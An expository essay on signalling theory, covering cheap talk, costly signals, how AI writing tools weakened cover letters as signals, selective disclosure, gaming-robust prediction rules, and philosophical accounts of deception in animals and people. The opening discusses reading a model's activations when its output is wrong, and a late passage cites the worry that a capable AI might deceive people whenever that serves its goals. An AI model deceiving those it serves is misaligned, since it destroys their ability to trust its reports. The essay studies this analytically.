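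A model's activations can therefore keep tracking the right answer when its output doesn't, and people can sometimes recover that answer from them. Mallen and colleagues could measure how well each classifier worked because they had introduced the errors themselves and knew the correct answers. But if a picture over the camera lens fools everyone, nobody can label that case correctly, and a reporter's good record on ordinary cases doesn't show whether it is tracking the diamond or the camera image.

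## When people choose a signal for its effect on the reader

A thief might hang a picture of the diamond in front of the vault's camera to fool whoever is watching the screen, and a used-car seller might bend the needle of the fuel gauge to fool buyers. If every seller did this, buyers would stop looking at the gauge. But people still learn from job applications and exam certificates, even though people produce them to make a good impression. Such signals can stay informative if the sender and receiver want partly the same thing, or if sending a misleading signal takes more effort or brings a heavier penalty than sending a truthful one.

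### Talk that costs nothing

*Cheap talk* is communication that the sender can produce without effort or expense and the receiver can't check. In 1982 the economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel worked out how much information it can convey when the sender's and receiver's interests only partly agree. Suppose a driver's trip will need between 0 and 100 litres of fuel, with every amount equally likely, and only a mechanic knows the amount. The driver wants to buy exactly what the trip needs. The mechanic earns a commission and wants the driver to buy 10 litres more. Each is less satisfied the further the purchase is from their preferred amount, whether above or below it.

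The mechanic can't usefully give exact figures. If the driver believed them, the mechanic would add 10 litres. A driver who expected this would subtract 10, so the mechanic would add 20, and so on. But vaguer messages can work. Suppose the mechanic says "a little" if the trip needs less than 30 litres and "a lot" if it needs more. The driver then buys 15 or 65 litres, the middle of each range. When the trip needs exactly 30 litres, the mechanic would like the driver to buy 40, and 15 and 65 are both 25 litres away from that. If the trip needs less than 30, the mechanic prefers the driver to buy 15, and if it needs more, 65, so the mechanic has no reason to lie.

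The closer their interests, the more the mechanic can say:

| Extra litres the mechanic wants to sell | Most detailed messages possible | Information about the fuel needed |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0–13, 13–47 or 47–100 litres | 1.40 bits |
| 10 | 0–30 or 30–100 litres | 0.88 bits |
| 25 or more | None that the driver can use | 0 bits |

Each range is wider than the one below it by four times the number of extra litres. With two messages, the driver buys 15 litres 30% of the time and 65 litres 70% of the time. This averages 50 litres, which is what the trips need on average, so the commission doesn't help the mechanic sell more. The conflict of interest only makes the messages vaguer, which leaves both the mechanic and the driver worse off.

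### Signals that cost more to fake

Job applicants all want employers to think they are able, so an employer learns little from hearing them say so. In 1973 the economist Michael Spence showed how employers could learn more from applicants' education, even if it taught nothing useful. Suppose half of all workers are worth 2 to an employer and the rest are worth 1. A year of education takes effort equivalent to 0.5 in pay for the able workers and 1 for the others. Employers pay 2 to anyone with at least 18 months of education and 1 to everybody else. The extra pay of 1 outweighs the effort of 18 months' education for able workers (0.75) but not for the others (1.5), so only the able workers get it, and employers can identify them by it.

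| Workers | Pay minus cost with 18 months of education | Pay with none |
|---|---|---|
| Able | 2 − 0.75 = 1.25 | 1 |
| Others | 2 − 1.5 = 0.5 | 1 |

The able workers study and the others don't, so employers are right to pay more for education. Any requirement between one and two years would separate the two groups this way. If a year of education cost both groups the same, they would make the same choice, and employers could learn nothing about ability from it.

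The signal can also be wasteful. If nobody could study, employers would pay everyone the average of 1.5, and both groups would be better off.

Biologists have a similar idea, the *handicap principle*, which Amotz Zahavi proposed in 1975. A gazelle that notices a cheetah may leap into the air with stiff legs. Leaping uses energy, and a weak gazelle couldn't leap as high, so the cheetah learns that this one would be hard to catch. Zahavi thought such signals are reliable because they are wasteful. Many biologists accepted this after Alan Grafen published a mathematical model in 1990.

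Critics object that honest signals needn't be wasteful. Michael Lachmann, Szabolcs Számadó and Carl Bergstrom showed in 2001 that honest signalling can require no sacrifice as long as cheating would do the cheater more harm than good. In the example above, education would work just as well as a signal if the able workers enjoyed it. Elizabeth Tibbetts and James Dale reported a possible case in 2004. Some paper wasps have facial patterns that indicate fighting ability and probably take few resources to grow. When the researchers painted wasps' faces to misrepresent their fighting ability, other wasps treated the painted wasps more aggressively. In 2020 Dustin Penn and Számadó argued that even Grafen's model doesn't support Zahavi, because its stronger animals signal more only when they get a better return from doing so.

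The critics seem right that waste matters less than whether sending a signal hurts dishonest senders more than honest ones. Their argument also explains how people who don't fully share interests can rely on ordinary speech. Speaking takes almost no effort, but a liar who is caught may lose friends or customers. This deterrent works best for claims that someone can eventually check.

### Skill at gaming the signal

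Spence's workers differ in only one way, so education reveals who is able. In practice people also differ in how easily they can improve a signal. Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Muddled Information*, study people with two hidden traits. Their *natural action* is what they would do if nobody were judging them, and their *gaming ability* is how easily they can do more than that. When the stakes rise or the signal becomes easier to manipulate, observers learn more about gaming ability and less about the natural action.

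A simplified case, which is not their full model, shows why. Suppose that an exam mark is

S = V + kG

where V is a student's understanding and G is skill at exam technique. The two are independent and follow bell curves with a variance of 1. The number k shows how much students exploit their technique, and it rises with the stakes. Understanding then accounts for a share 1/(1 + k²) of the variance in marks.

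| k | Share of variance due to understanding | Information about understanding | Information about exam technique |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | Complete | 0 bits |
| 1 | 50% | 0.5 bits | 0.5 bits |
| 3 | 10% | 0.08 bits | 1.66 bits |

At k = 3, the marks are a poor guide for a university seeking good physicists but an excellent one for a company hiring exam coaches.

Gaming makes marks less informative when students differ in exam technique for reasons unrelated to their understanding. If all students were equally good at technique, gaming would waste their time but raise every mark by the same amount, leaving the ranking unchanged. If students who understood more were also better at technique, gaming could even make marks more informative, much as education signals ability in Spence's example because able workers find it easier to get.

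Frankel and Kartik also find that showing a signal to more people can make it less informative for those who already use it. Suppose a university relies on exam marks, and employers then start to ask for them too. Students have more to gain from a high mark, so they practise exam technique more. If k rises from 1 to 2, the share of variance in marks due to understanding falls from 50% to 20%, and the university learns less from the marks.

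### Cover letters after an AI writing tool

Language models have suddenly made some signals easier to produce, so researchers can see what happens to those signals. *Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2026) studies Freelancer.com, where employers post short jobs and workers bid for them with a price and a cover letter. On 19 April 2023, the site introduced a tool that writes a letter tailored to the job with one click. Only workers on the more expensive membership plans could use it, and employers couldn't see who had it.

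The data cover 5.8 million bids for about 114,000 jobs over eight months. The researchers measured tailoring by how many distinctive words a letter shared with the job post. They estimated the tool's effect on workers by comparing the change among those with access to the change among those without. Access raised tailoring by 0.16 standard deviations on average, and using the tool raised it by 1.31. Workers whose earlier letters had been less tailored gained the most. This is how a Spence-type signal should fail, since the tool most reduced the effort of writing a good letter for the people who had found it hardest.

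Before the tool arrived, workers with more tailored letters were more likely to get a *callback*, a private message from the employer. Afterwards, the correlation between tailoring and callbacks fell by 52%. It fell within a month, for letters written with and without the tool, and by more among employers who had recently hired similar workers. The correlation between callbacks and a worker's reputation score on the site rose by 22%. Reputation is harder to fake, but relying on it makes it difficult for newcomers to find work.

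The 52% figure is less secure than the estimates for individual workers because it compares the whole market before and after the launch. GPT-4, which can also write cover letters, had come out a month earlier. Cui and colleagues assume that its effect had levelled off by then and give evidence for this, but other AI tools could still explain some of the fall. The estimate that access raised a worker's own chance of a callback by 5.2% also isn't robust. A correlation with callbacks measures how employers respond to letters, which may differ from what the letters reveal about workers.

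Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, provide evidence on that last point from coding jobs on the same site. They used a language model to judge how well each application fitted the job, and click records to measure how long the worker spent on it. Before language models were widely used, an application that was better by one standard deviation helped a worker as much as lowering the bid by $26. Better applications also came from workers who put in more effort, and those workers were more likely to complete the job. Afterwards, the quality of a hired worker's application no longer predicted whether they would complete the job. Among applications written with the site's tool, the better ones had taken less effort.

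Galdin and Silbert then built a model of the market in which able workers find it easier to write good applications, as in Spence's theory. They estimated the model using data from before language models and simulated what would happen if employers could learn nothing from applications. In the simulation, employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often, and average wages fell by 5%. Able workers lose out partly because they tend to charge more, and employers can compare only prices and public records.

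These figures describe an extreme case in which written applications lose all their value and nothing replaces them. They also depend on the model, because the researchers infer ability from workers' bids and effort. Cui and colleagues found no change in overall hiring or wages in the months after the tool arrived, but this doesn't contradict the simulation, because letters had lost only part of their value. The simulation does suggest that reputation is a weak replacement. Galdin and Silbert estimate a correlation of 0.55 between applications and ability, which would be about 0.26 bits of information if both followed bell curves. Everything else employers could see about a worker, including reputation, explained only about 3% of the variation in ability, or about 0.02 bits.

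### Complex prose in scientific papers

Scientists also use writing as a signal. Careful researchers tend to describe their work precisely, so a busy reviewer may take polished, complex prose as a sign of good research. In *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested whether such prose still indicates good research, using 2.1 million papers posted online between 2018 and mid-2024, usually before peer review.

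To identify papers written with AI help, the researchers asked a language model to rewrite abstracts from before 2023 and compared its choice of words with the originals. They measured complexity by the length of sentences and words, and quality by whether a paper posted since 2023 had appeared in a peer-reviewed journal or conference by June 2024. More complex writing went with a higher chance of publication among papers without signs of AI help, but a lower chance among papers with them. The researchers found the same reversal in reviewers' scores for 7,243 papers submitted to a machine learning conference, which is useful because the scores don't depend on how quickly a journal publishes.

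The study doesn't show that AI assistance caused the reversal. Researchers who chose to use language models may have differed from those who didn't. The detection method covered only abstracts and probably missed text that authors had heavily edited. Publication and reviewers' scores are also proxies for quality. Some reviewers may have recognised a language model's style and marked papers down for it, in which case complex prose would predict rejection even if the research was good.

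When a reviewer can't tell which authors had help, the positive relationship in one group and the negative relationship in the other partly cancel, so complexity becomes a weaker guide for every paper, including those that people wrote by themselves. Kusumegi and colleagues worry that reviewers will rely more on authors' reputations and institutions, as employers on Freelancer.com did with workers.

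### Choosing among true statements

A sender can mislead a receiver without saying anything false. Yudkowsky describes a "clever arguer" at an auction of two sealed boxes, one of which contains a diamond. The owner of one box hires the arguer, who first writes down the conclusion that this box contains the diamond and then looks for true facts to support it. The conclusion depends only on which owner hired the arguer, whatever facts the arguer then finds.

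The arguer's facts may still be evidence, but their strength depends on how the arguer chose them. Suppose a mechanic who inspects a car gives a favourable report 60% of the time if the car is good and 40% of the time if it is bad. A seller shows a buyer three genuine, favourable reports from different mechanics, whose errors are independent.

| How the seller chose the reports | Likelihood ratio for a good car |
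|---|---|
| Asked three mechanics and showed every report | 3.4 |
| Asked ten and showed three favourable reports, as planned | 1.2 |
| Asked ten and showed every favourable report | 0.2 |

In the second row, the reports show only that at least three of the ten were favourable, which is likely even for a bad car. In the third row, they imply that the other seven were unfavourable, so the three favourable reports are evidence that the car is bad. A buyer who knows the seller's method can allow for it, but the reports are the same in each case.

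The economist Paul Milgrom showed in 1981 that this kind of selection can fail to hide anything. Suppose every seller has a certificate that grades their car from 0 to 100, with all grades equally likely. Sellers can hide the certificate but can't alter it. If buyers assumed that a car without a certificate was average, at 50, every seller with a higher grade would show theirs. The hidden grades would then average 25, so sellers with grades above 25 would show theirs too. The same reasoning repeats until every seller with a grade above 0 gains by showing it, so buyers can infer every grade.

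This *unravelling* requires buyers to know that the seller has a certificate. If half of all sellers have none, a seller with a bad grade can pretend to be one of them. In equilibrium, sellers with grades below about 41 don't show their certificates, and buyers value any car offered without one at about 41. Buyers must also be suspicious enough when a seller shows nothing. In a laboratory experiment published in 2021 by Ginger Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin, people who received no information didn't assume the worst often enough, and senders with bad news often gained by withholding it.

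The person who selects the statements may not be the person who makes them. Suppose a company's engineers test many copies of a product, and each test is as reliable as a mechanic's report. Managers publish every favourable result but only a fifth of the unfavourable ones. Every engineer may be honest and every published result accurate. But if a reader picks a published result at random and it is favourable, the likelihood ratio for a good product is about 1.15 instead of 1.5. A published unfavourable result is stronger evidence than usual, at about 2 to 1 against the product instead of 1.5 to 1. Agreement among the published results is also less reassuring than it looks, because the managers selected them all in the same way.

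### Prediction rules that allow for gaming

A reader who expects people to game a signal can choose in advance how much to rely on it. *Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (2019), the follow-up to Frankel and Kartik's paper, models people who change their behaviour in proportion to their gaming ability and to the weight the decision rule gives that behaviour. In the exam example, suppose a university estimates each student's understanding as the mark times a weight, w, and students exploit their technique more as w rises, with k = 3w.

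| Weight on marks | k | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (correct if nobody games the exam) | 3 | 9 |
| 0.40 (best fit to the marks that this weight produces) | 1.2 | 0.60 |
| 0.33 (best after allowing for how students respond) | 1 | 0.56 |
| 0 (ignore the marks) | 0 | 1 |

When students game the exam, the weight that would work perfectly without gaming is nine times worse than ignoring the marks. The university does best with a weight slightly lower than the one that fits the data, because a lower weight gives students less reason to game the exam. It has to stick to this weight, since an analyst who looked only at the resulting marks would recommend raising it.

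Many companies instead retrain their prediction rules whenever behaviour changes. In this example, the weight on marks never settles and ends up alternating between about 0.87 and 0.13. A high weight leads to a lot of gaming, so the next rule gives marks little weight. Students then stop gaming, marks look reliable again, and the weight goes back up.

Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025), in *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, tested a rule that allows for gaming in a field experiment in Kenya. (*Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* was an earlier version of the study.) Many Kenyan lenders use data from people's phones to decide who gets a loan, and borrowers try to find out what raises their limit. The researchers couldn't legally make loans, so they built an app that recorded how 1,557 people in Nairobi used their phones and paid them according to what it predicted about them. The experiment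 had four steps:

1. In some weeks, the app recorded people's normal behaviour without rewarding any of it.
2. In others, it offered money for one particular behaviour, such as 12 shillings (about 12 US cents) for each incoming call. This showed how easily people could change each behaviour.
3. The researchers calculated two kinds of rule for predicting traits such as income. A standard rule assumed that people would behave normally, and a robust rule allowed for the changes they would make to earn more.
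4. The app then offered people up to 1,000 shillings if it guessed, for example, that they had a high income. Some of them saw the formula and others didn't.

Texts were much easier to manipulate than calls. According to the estimates, a reward of half a cent per action would lead a typical person to make about one more call a week but send about 14 more texts. The standard rule for income gave texts a lot of weight because people with higher incomes normally sent fewer of them. The robust rule cut the weight on outgoing texts by almost three-quarters and relied mainly on outgoing calls.

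The researchers measured error by the typical difference between what a rule paid people and what it should have paid them, given their true traits. Across all the traits they tested, the errors were:

| Formula | Standard rule | Robust rule |
|---|---|---|
| Secret | $3.78 | $3.71 |
| Disclosed | $4.64 | $4.13 |

Disclosing the standard formula raised its error by 23%. A disclosed robust formula had an error only 9.3% higher than the undisclosed standard formula. When people knew the formula, the robust formula's error was 11% lower than the standard formula's, a difference unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.02). For income alone, the robust formula's advantage was 5% and could easily have been due to chance.

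In the latest online appendix, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2026) repeat these average errors. They chose which traits to test partly because the two rules differed enough on those traits, and they acknowledge that these traits may be more sensitive to manipulation than others. The average benefit could therefore be smaller for other traits. Both kinds of rule also had little information to predict from, since normal phone use explained only about 3% of the variation in income or in intelligence test scores.

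The model of gaming greatly overestimated the error of the disclosed standard rules, predicting $7.78 when the actual error was $4.64, but its prediction of $4.02 for the robust rules was close to the actual $4.13. Björkegren and colleagues conclude that the method works mainly by avoiding rules that are easy to game, so rough estimates of the cost of gaming may be enough. They also asked 171 people to guess how much Kenyans would change each behaviour for money. The guesses had a correlation of only 0.30 with the costs measured in the experiment. But in simulations with disclosed formulas, rules based on the guesses predicted income clearly better than standard rules did, and predicted intelligence about equally well.

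## What a deceptive signal means

A buyer who knows that some sellers bend the needles of their fuel gauges will treat "full" as weaker evidence of a full tank. Once every buyer does this, it is less obvious that a bent needle deceives anyone, because buyers correctly take "full" to mean that the tank is full or the gauge is rigged.

*Maybe Lying Can't Exist?!* raises the same puzzle about words. Suppose someone teaching a child to talk says "dog" while pointing to a dog 80% of the time and to a tree 20% of the time. The teacher might be lying about the trees. But if a signal means whatever it makes probable, any lie that people tell often enough becomes part of what the words mean. "Dog" would then mean "probably a dog, possibly a tree", and the teacher would never say anything false.

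### Fireflies that copy a mating signal

Female Photinus fireflies flash to attract males. Female Photuris fireflies copy the flash and eat the Photinus males that approach. *Maybe Lying Can’t Exist?!* puts numbers on a simplified version, in which a male is exploring a new area:

| What the male has seen | Mate | Predator | Nothing there |
|---|---|---|---|
| No signal yet | 1/3 | 1/6 | 1/2 |
| A flash, when only mates flash | 1 | 0 | 0 |
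| A flash, once predators flash too and males have adapted | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 |

The first predators to copy the flash meet males that still respond as if only mates flashed. When these males see a predator's flash, they act as though the chance of a predator had fallen from 1/6 to 0. Males that have adapted no longer treat a flash as ruling out a predator. Mates and predators now flash equally reliably, so a mate is still twice as likely as a predator after a flash, as it was before.

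Adapted males may still do best to approach a flash. If a mate is worth 10, a predator −10 and searching an area −2, approaching is worth −0.3 on average without a signal and 1.3 after a flash. The mimicry raises the mutual information between flashes and what the area contains from 0.92 bits to 1 bit, but halves the information about whether there is a mate, from 0.92 bits to 0.46.

In *Toward a Formal Analysis of Deceptive Signaling*, Fallis and Lewis quote Skyrms's 2010 definition of deception. A signal misleads if it lowers the probability of the true state or raises the probability of a false one. A misleading signal is deceptive if the sender sends it systematically and gains from it at the receiver's expense, compared with what would happen if the receiver knew the truth. By this definition, predators still deceive adapted males. A predator's flash doubles the probability of a mate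 when the true state is a predator, and the predator gets a meal it would not get if the male knew the truth.

This matches what most people would say, but the definition is too broad. A real mate's flash also counts as misleading, because it doubles the probability of a predator. The flash isn't deceptive, because the male would approach even if he knew the truth, so the mate gains nothing at his expense.

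### Does an expected lie still mislead?

Fallis and Lewis object that Skyrms's definition treats ordinary learning as being misled. Suppose a ball is under one of three cups, and somebody lifts the third cup and finds nothing. The probability that the ball is under each remaining cup rises from 1/3 to 1/2, so one false possibility becomes more probable even though the person has only ruled out another.

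Fallis and Lewis propose that a signal misleads only if it makes the receiver's probabilities less accurate overall. A predator's flash raises the probability of the true state from 1/6 to 1/3 and correctly rules out the possibility that the area is empty. They therefore accept that predators no longer deceive adapted males, but still call the behaviour sneaky.

They don't commit to one measure of accuracy, and with these numbers the choice makes no difference. The logarithmic measure depends only on the probability of the true state, which rises, so it improves. The Brier score, which adds up the squared gaps between the probabilities and the truth, also improves, falling from 1.06 to 0.89. If mates were in 45% of areas and predators in only 5%, the two measures would disagree. A flash would still double the probability of a predator, to 10%, so the logarithmic measure would improve. But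 the Brier score would worsen, from 1.36 to 1.62, because the male would be 90% sure of a mate that isn't there.

The answer also depends on how we divide up the states. In an example from a comment on *Maybe Lying Can’t Exist?!*, 98% of people tell the truth, half of them good and half evil, and the other 2% are evil and lie. If a stranger claims to be good, the probability that they are an evil liar rises from 2% to 4%. But the probability that they are evil at all falls from 51% to 4%, which is what the liar wanted. Similarly, if the only states are "mate" and "no mate", a predator's flash lowers the probability of the true state from 2/3 to 1/3, so it misleads by any measure. Fallis and Lewis's concession therefore depends on counting "predator" and "nothing there" as different states.

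### Better beliefs and a worse decision

Another comment on *Maybe Lying Can't Exist?!* describes a signal that raises the probability of the truth and still sends the receiver the wrong way. A seeker is looking for an object that is equally likely to be north, east, south or west. Walking towards the object is best, and walking directly away from it is worst. Two-thirds of witnesses want to help and give the right direction, while the rest want to hinder and give the opposite one. The seeker knows all this.

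Suppose the object is in the north and a hostile witness says "south":

| Direction | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|
| North (true) | 25% | 33% |
| South | 25% | 67% |
| East or west | 50% | 0% |

The seeker now considers the true direction more likely than before, but walks south, which is the worst choice. Following the advice is reasonable, since a random witness is right twice as often as wrong. The lie is informative by the logarithmic measure but misleading by the Brier score. The commenter argues that a decision depends on all the probabilities, not just that of the true state. Similarly, a predator's flash raises the probabilities of both a mate and a predator, and males approach because of the possible mate.

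Martínez, in *Deception as Cooperation*, notes that the definitions from Skyrms and from Fallis and Lewis both leave out payoffs. He suggests that a distorted picture of the payoffs may matter more to a receiver than one of the probabilities. That seems right for the seeker and the fireflies, but payoffs alone can't define misleading signals, because true information can also leave a receiver worse off in a particular case. If a forecaster correctly gives a 90% chance of rain and it doesn't rain, somebody who carried an umbrella all day would have done better without the forecast.

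### Finding a meaning that can be false

Fallis and Lewis (2021) changed their position on mimicry in *Animal deception and the content of signals*, offering an account of content on which mimicry does mislead and deceive the receiver. Several other philosophers also separate what a signal means from what it makes probable.

Birch shows in *Propositional content in signalling systems* why no signal can be false under Skyrms's theory. In that theory, a signal means that one of the states it doesn't rule out is the case, and it rules out a state only if senders never send it in that state. A false signal would therefore have to be sent in a state in which it is never sent, which is impossible.

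Birch's solution uses *separating equilibria*, in which each state has its own signal. A signal's content is the information it would carry at the separating equilibrium nearest to what the population actually does. If no separating equilibrium exists, we look for the smallest change to the costs and benefits that would create one.

His example is a game in which a thirsty animal can ask a relative for water. If the two are siblings, each values the other's gains and losses half as much as its own. Water is worth 10 to a needy animal and 5 to a healthy one. The donor loses 4 by giving water, and the other animal loses 1 by asking. A healthy animal that gets water gains 5 minus half of the donor's 4, or 3, which is more than the 1 it loses by asking. If most animals are healthy, there is an equilibrium in which needy animals always ask, 40% of requests come from healthy ones, and donors grant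 a third of requests.

Under Skyrms's theory, these requests have no definite content, because they don't rule out either state. But if asking cost from 3 to 8, healthy animals would stop and needy ones would continue, so a request would always indicate need. On Birch's account, a request therefore means "I am needy" even at the lower cost, so 40% of requests are false.

The same reasoning works for fireflies if copying the flash could harm predators more than a meal would benefit them. Only mates would then flash, so the flash means "mate" and the predator's flash is false. But there would be silence both when a predator is present and when nothing is there, so this is a separating equilibrium only if we count those as one state. Birch calls the question of how to divide the world into states the *partition problem* and has no solution to it. Vervet monkeys sometimes give their leopard call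 for cheetahs, and whether that is an error depends on whether leopards and cheetahs count as different states.

Skyrms and Barrett (2019), in *Propositional content in signals*, determine a signal's content from situations where sender and receiver have the same interests. A male and a mate both gain if he approaches, so we ignore the predators and look at how mates use the flash. On this account, the flash means "mate", and a third of flashes are false however well males have adapted. "Wolf" gets its meaning from villagers who want to warn each other, and would keep that meaning even if most cries of "wolf" were false alarms.

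The two accounts can disagree even when nobody has a reason to lie. Suppose a sender uses signal 1 for both state 1 and state 2. In state 3 it usually sends signal 3 but occasionally sends signal 2. In the nearest separating equilibrium, signal 2 stands for state 2, so on Birch's account signal 2 already means state 2, even though the sender has never used it in that state. Skyrms and Barrett take it to mean state 3, which is more plausible. Their account also works for the fireflies without our having to imagine a change in costs. But it assigns no meaning to a signal if sender and receiver never share an interest.

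### Lying without deceiving

If the flash means "mate", a predator's flash can be false without giving an adapted male the wrong probabilities. Sobel (2019), in *Lying and Deception in Games*, makes a similar distinction for people. Lying is saying something false by the accepted meaning of the words, however anyone will react, while deception depends on what the hearer will believe. If employers know that every reference letter exaggerates and allow for it, the letters contain lies that deceive nobody. Sobel assumes that words have accepted meanings, and Skyrms and Barrett help explain where those meanings could come from.

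For Sobel, a message is deceptive, roughly, if the sender could have sent another that would have left the hearer with beliefs closer to the truth. A predatory firefly that copies a mate's flash therefore deceives males if it could have sent a flash that they recognise as a predator's. If its only alternative is silence, which adapted males take to mean that nothing is there, the copied flash isn't deceptive. This test is useful when senders have a whole language available, but for fireflies its result depends on signals that predators don't use.

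In *Deception as Mimicry*, Artiga and Paternotte (2023) focus instead on the receiver's internal state. They consider a trait deceptive if its function is to cause a false representation in the receiver by partly copying something else. Their definition includes stick insects, which deceive predators without sending signals. It excludes the resemblance between monarch and viceroy butterflies, which both taste unpleasant. The resemblance stops a bird from telling them apart, but its function isn't to make the bird believe anything false.

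This definition doesn't require the sender to benefit, which helps with a case in Withrington's *Teleosemantics and Animal Communication*. A fungus makes infected male cicadas give the wing-flick signal of females ready to mate, which attracts other males and spreads the infection. The signal benefits the fungus, not the cicada that sends it. But to apply the definition, we need to know what the receiver's internal state represents. If a male firefly's brain state represented only a certain pattern of light, as some theories of frog vision would suggest, a predator flashing that pattern would not make the state false.

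### Why lies need honest signals

*Maybe Lying Can’t Exist?!* compares a lie to a hole, which can't exist without some material around it. Skyrms and Barrett illustrate this with a simulation based on capuchin monkeys. Low-ranking capuchins sometimes give false alarm calls near food, and in one study these calls made nearby dominant monkeys flee about 40% of the time. The simulation has two stages:

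1. A sender and a receiver learn an honest code for "predator" and "no predator", using urns as in the game with the mechanic and the driver.
2. The sender gains the ability to notice when there is no predator but there is food to steal. It can then give the alarm signal instead of the honest one, and a successful lie adds two balls to its urns instead of one.

Senders had a chance to lie in a quarter of the rounds. After a million rounds, they had lied successfully in about 90% of those rounds. Receivers kept fleeing because roughly two-thirds of the alarms were true. When chances to lie were much more common, lying eventually destroyed the signalling code it depended on.

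The lies in this simulation depend on a code that the sender first used honestly. The sender and receiver could not have developed this code if their interests had always been opposed, because whenever the receiver found a pattern in the signals that helped it predict the state, the sender would have had a reason to change the pattern.

### A fair code that counts as deceptive

When a sender's and a receiver's interests partly agree, it can be hard to tell deception from compromise. Skyrms illustrated his definition of deception with a game in which the sender hides whether the state is 1 or 2, so the receiver chooses a compromise act. The sender then gets 10 points instead of the 2 it would get if the receiver knew the state, and the receiver gets 8 instead of 10. In state 3, both can get 10.

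Martínez analyses this game with *rate-distortion theory*, the part of information theory that deals with imperfect copies. He treats the sender and receiver as together forming a channel from states to acts. *Distortion* is how far a player's payoff falls short of the best possible, and the *rate* is the mutual information between states and acts. The theory gives the lowest rate that keeps average distortion within a chosen limit. For example, if three equally likely states each require a different act, guessing gives the wrong act two-thirds of the time at a rate of 0 bits, while always choosing the right act requires 1.58 bits.

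When interests differ, each player has its own distortion, and some combinations are impossible at any rate. In Skyrms's game, the best possible codes trade one player's payoff against the other's:

| Code | Sender's average points | Receiver's average points |
|---|---|---|
| Hides whether the state is 1 or 2 | 10 | 8.7 |
| Halfway between | 7.3 | 9.3 |
| Reveals the state | 4.7 | 10 |

The halfway code seems fair, since each player gives up half of what is in dispute. In Martínez's version, the sender signals for the compromise act 70% of the time in state 1 and 30% of the time in state 2. When the sender uses this signal in state 2, the probability of state 2 falls from 33% to 30%, and the sender gets 10 points instead of 2. The signal is therefore deceptive by Skyrms's definition and also misleading by the measures Fallis and Lewis consider. Martínez concludes that we should look at the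 whole code, not just one signal, before calling a sender manipulative. He adds that receivers can also manipulate senders, by refusing to perform the compromise act.

His example is stronger against Skyrms than against Fallis and Lewis. *Comment on “Deception as Cooperation”* describes a simpler compromise, in which the sender sometimes reveals whether the state is 1 or 2 and sometimes hides it. If the sender hides it half the time in each state, both players get the same average payoffs as with the halfway code. The signal that hides the state only rules out state 3, so it isn't misleading in Fallis and Lewis's sense, but it is still deceptive by Skyrms's definition. A fair code therefore needn't contain signals that make the receiver's beliefs less accurate.

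Neither version of the compromise is an equilibrium. As long as the receiver trusts the signals, the sender gains by using the compromise signal every time the state is 1 or 2. The two players would need some way to enforce the agreement.

### Statements chosen for their effect

*Comment on “Deception as Cooperation”* agrees with Martínez that senders with different interests will be strategic about what they reveal, but holds that a single signal in a shared code can still be deceptive. It distinguishes signals optimised to show what matters for a decision from signals optimised to control someone else's decision. Its hypothetical example is a health agency that advises the public against face masks so that doctors won't run short. Judged only by its consequences, the advice may be a good choice of signal, but it is not an attempt to tell people how to avoid disease.

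On Demski's account, this difference affects what a signal means, because a symbol means what some process optimised it to reflect accurately. Natural selection favoured the predator's flash because it brought males closer, not because it was accurate. *Teleosemantics!* describes lying in similar terms, as optimising for the audience to believe something different from what one believes oneself.

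This is why agents that care only about consequences are a problem for his account, since they seem to choose every statement for its effect rather than its accuracy. Demski connects this worry with AI, because a capable system might deceive people whenever that served its goals. But he says such agents can still aim for accuracy when they cooperate, though he has no detailed explanation of how.

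Signalling games supply part of that account. A mechanic who wants the driver to refuel at the right time chooses a lamp for its effect on the driver, and the most effective lamp is one that shows accurately whether the tank is empty. If the mechanic earns a commission on fuel, the lamp that best serves the mechanic is no longer the most accurate one, and only vaguer messages remain credible. Agents that care only about consequences can therefore communicate to the extent that their interests agree or penalties deter lying.

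A hostile witness says "south" only to make the seeker walk south, and this works because helpful witnesses use the word accurately. If all witnesses were hostile and the seeker knew it, the seeker would walk north on hearing "south". The witnesses would then do better to name directions at random, and the seeker would learn nothing from them.
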